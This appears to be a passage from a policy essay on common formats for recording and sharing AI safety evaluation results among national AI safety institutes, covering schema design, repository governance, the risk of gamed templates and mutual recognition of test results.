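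The requirement is narrow. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, drafters of the chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. The requirement covers the developers' own tests and does not bind UK AISI or its American counterpart. A developer could also satisfy the AI Office privately, so the public records of developers' tests might stay as empty as Reuel and colleagues found them.

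Regulators could also read "reproducible" differently. Suppose an agent completes a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a second team using the same set-up gets 6 of 10. A statistician would accept the two results as consistent, but a regulator who needs to know whether the agent succeeds at least half the time might not.

A common format can avoid much of this disagreement by recording facts and leaving the verdict to each country. The record would give 3 successes in 10 attempts, the token budget and the state of the safeguards. An EU official could then ask for more attempts before relying on the result, while a Japanese official might accept it as a preliminary finding. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) proposes something similar for different industries. The general standard would set only the structure of the evidence, with "hooks" where each industry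 adds its own thresholds. A standard for medical software, for instance, could add a minimum accuracy for sorting patients by urgency.

### Fields that are hard to share

Batzner and colleagues' schema does not let contributors add top-level fields to a record. To record the state of the safeguards or the reason for withholding a checkpoint name, institutes would need to agree on wording for the free-form notes or propose a change to the schema.

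The repository's rule against deleting records makes sense for wrong scores but causes problems for sensitive material. An institute that accidentally published part of a jailbreak would need to remove the text, not just mark the record as retracted. The AI Office has a legal duty to delete data it no longer needs, so it might be unable to put some of its results in a permanent archive.

Every Eval Ever gives the English and Korean versions of a question unrelated fingerprints because their text differs. South Korea's comparison in the 2025 exercise worked because its team knew which English task each Korean one came from. A shared format would need an identifier that stays the same across languages. It would also need to record the version of the translation and the country whose staff labelled the answers. Otherwise, differences in how strictly staff labelled answers could be mistaken for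 differences between languages.

Agents have so many settings that the model's name can be one of the less useful parts of a record. Results in the repository for CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, illustrate this. The two programs in the table give a model its tools and guide it through a task.

| Program that ran the model | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
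|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |

Opus 4.5 is far ahead when run with Claude Code and behind when run with CORE-Agent, so an institute that recorded only the model and the benchmark could correctly report either order. The schema can store details of an agent's tools and the simulated computer it worked on, but whoever runs the test has to enter them.

### Who would keep the records

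Today, a community project hosted on Hugging Face keeps the largest collection of records. Its core maintainers have the final say on disputed changes. They don't decide which of two valid but conflicting records is right, though they can mark one as disputed. Batzner and colleagues wrote that no dispute had yet arisen, so nobody knows how well the rules work when a company objects to a bad score.

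Volunteers run Evaluation Cards. Its rules require maintainers to declare conflicts of interest and give the public 21 days to comment on major changes. If fewer than two maintainers remain active, the project will only fix errors and security problems until it finds more. An ordinary server with four processors can rebuild the whole collection in under 20 minutes, so most of the effort goes into checking records, answering complaints and maintaining the software.

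A government that relied on such a collection would probably want firmer guarantees. The Network could run one itself, but Britain, as coordinator, has no authority over other members, and one government would have to host the collection. After the American order of June 2026, members have reason to worry about depending on another country's servers. They could instead agree on the format and each publish their own records, linked from a shared index. A country could then withdraw only its own records, and each institute would pay for its own staff.

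Restricted records would need a separate system. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that institutes will need secure ways to share information such as collections of dangerous replies. If public and restricted records used the same format, a partner could at least see which fields the public version left out.

### Whether templates invite gaming

The Network's members could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, and the Canadian institute has warned that rigid approaches could encourage gaming or hold back new methods. Both worries are reasonable. A complete record of a test with 20 easy questions could look better than an honest account of a difficult test. Reuel and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for the risk that a developer presents complete paperwork as proof of a good evaluation. Partly for this reason, they give no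 grades or pass marks, though they accept that they can't fully prevent it.

A form may also have no place for a new kind of test. In a study of whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory, the participants, their training and the weeks of work matter more than the chatbot's temperature or limit on reply length. If the form required those two settings, the researchers would have to invent values or leave their study out.

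Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards both argue that a format doesn't have to be rigid. Every Eval Ever requires few fields and accepts partial records. Its maintainers can add fields in a new version, and old records stay valid under their original version. When Evaluation Cards changes the meaning of an existing field, its rules require the old version to keep working for at least 90 days.

A schema that accepts partial records is a good answer to the worry about new methods, but it also accepts the 98% of rows with no known hosting platform. Accepting such gaps makes sense for old results, but institutes writing up new tests have no good reason to leave them. They could use the same flexible schema and agree on a short list of fields that members always fill in, such as the model version, the safeguards, the sampling settings, the token budget and the number of attempts, with "withheld"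 and "not applicable" as acceptable answers. A determined evaluator could still game the form, and only reading the logs or replicating the test would catch that.

### Accepting another country's results

An institute may be able to read another's record without accepting its result. Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, distinguishes between having similar policies and having institutions that work in similar ways. Similar ways of working can let institutions recognise each other's work and avoid repeating it.

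The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has had a system for sharing chemical test data since 1981. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice, the other members must accept the data when they assess that chemical, so companies avoid duplicate tests. Government inspectors check that laboratories follow the principles. Each country still decides for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

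Institutes could adopt the same division, but the comparison with chemicals fails on three points. Chemical laboratories can use the same guideline for years, while UK AISI needed a harder cyber range within months because models had solved the old one. Anyone with the right permits can buy a sample of a chemical and test it again, but only the developer can provide a closed model, and it may have changed since the first test. The chemicals system also depends on inspectors who can examine a laboratory's raw data. An institute whose logs contain secrets, or whose tests are classified, could not give a foreign government the assurance that such inspections provide.

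Software certification is a closer match, and its history is less encouraging. Countries recognise each other's certificates under the Common Criteria, an international standard for computer product security. *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) reports interviews with people who work with the standard. Some saw clear differences between American and European practice, and some said the mutual recognition did not work. An interviewee who worked with a different standard thought evaluators in different countries did "the same things", and credited a deliberate effort by laboratories to be more consistent. The Network's joint exercises are a similar effort, but they have not yet shown that members get the same results when they test agents.

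*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national AI governance, gives credit to countries whose accreditation bodies have joined international recognition agreements. Those agreements cover laboratories and certifiers in general, so membership is weak evidence that a country can test an advanced model.

If institutes recognise one another's results too early, testing could get worse. According to the study of software certification, when evaluators are inconsistent, companies may look for the one with the easiest process. AI developers already choose which institutes get their unreleased models, so if every member had to accept every other member's results, a developer could take its model to the least demanding institute.
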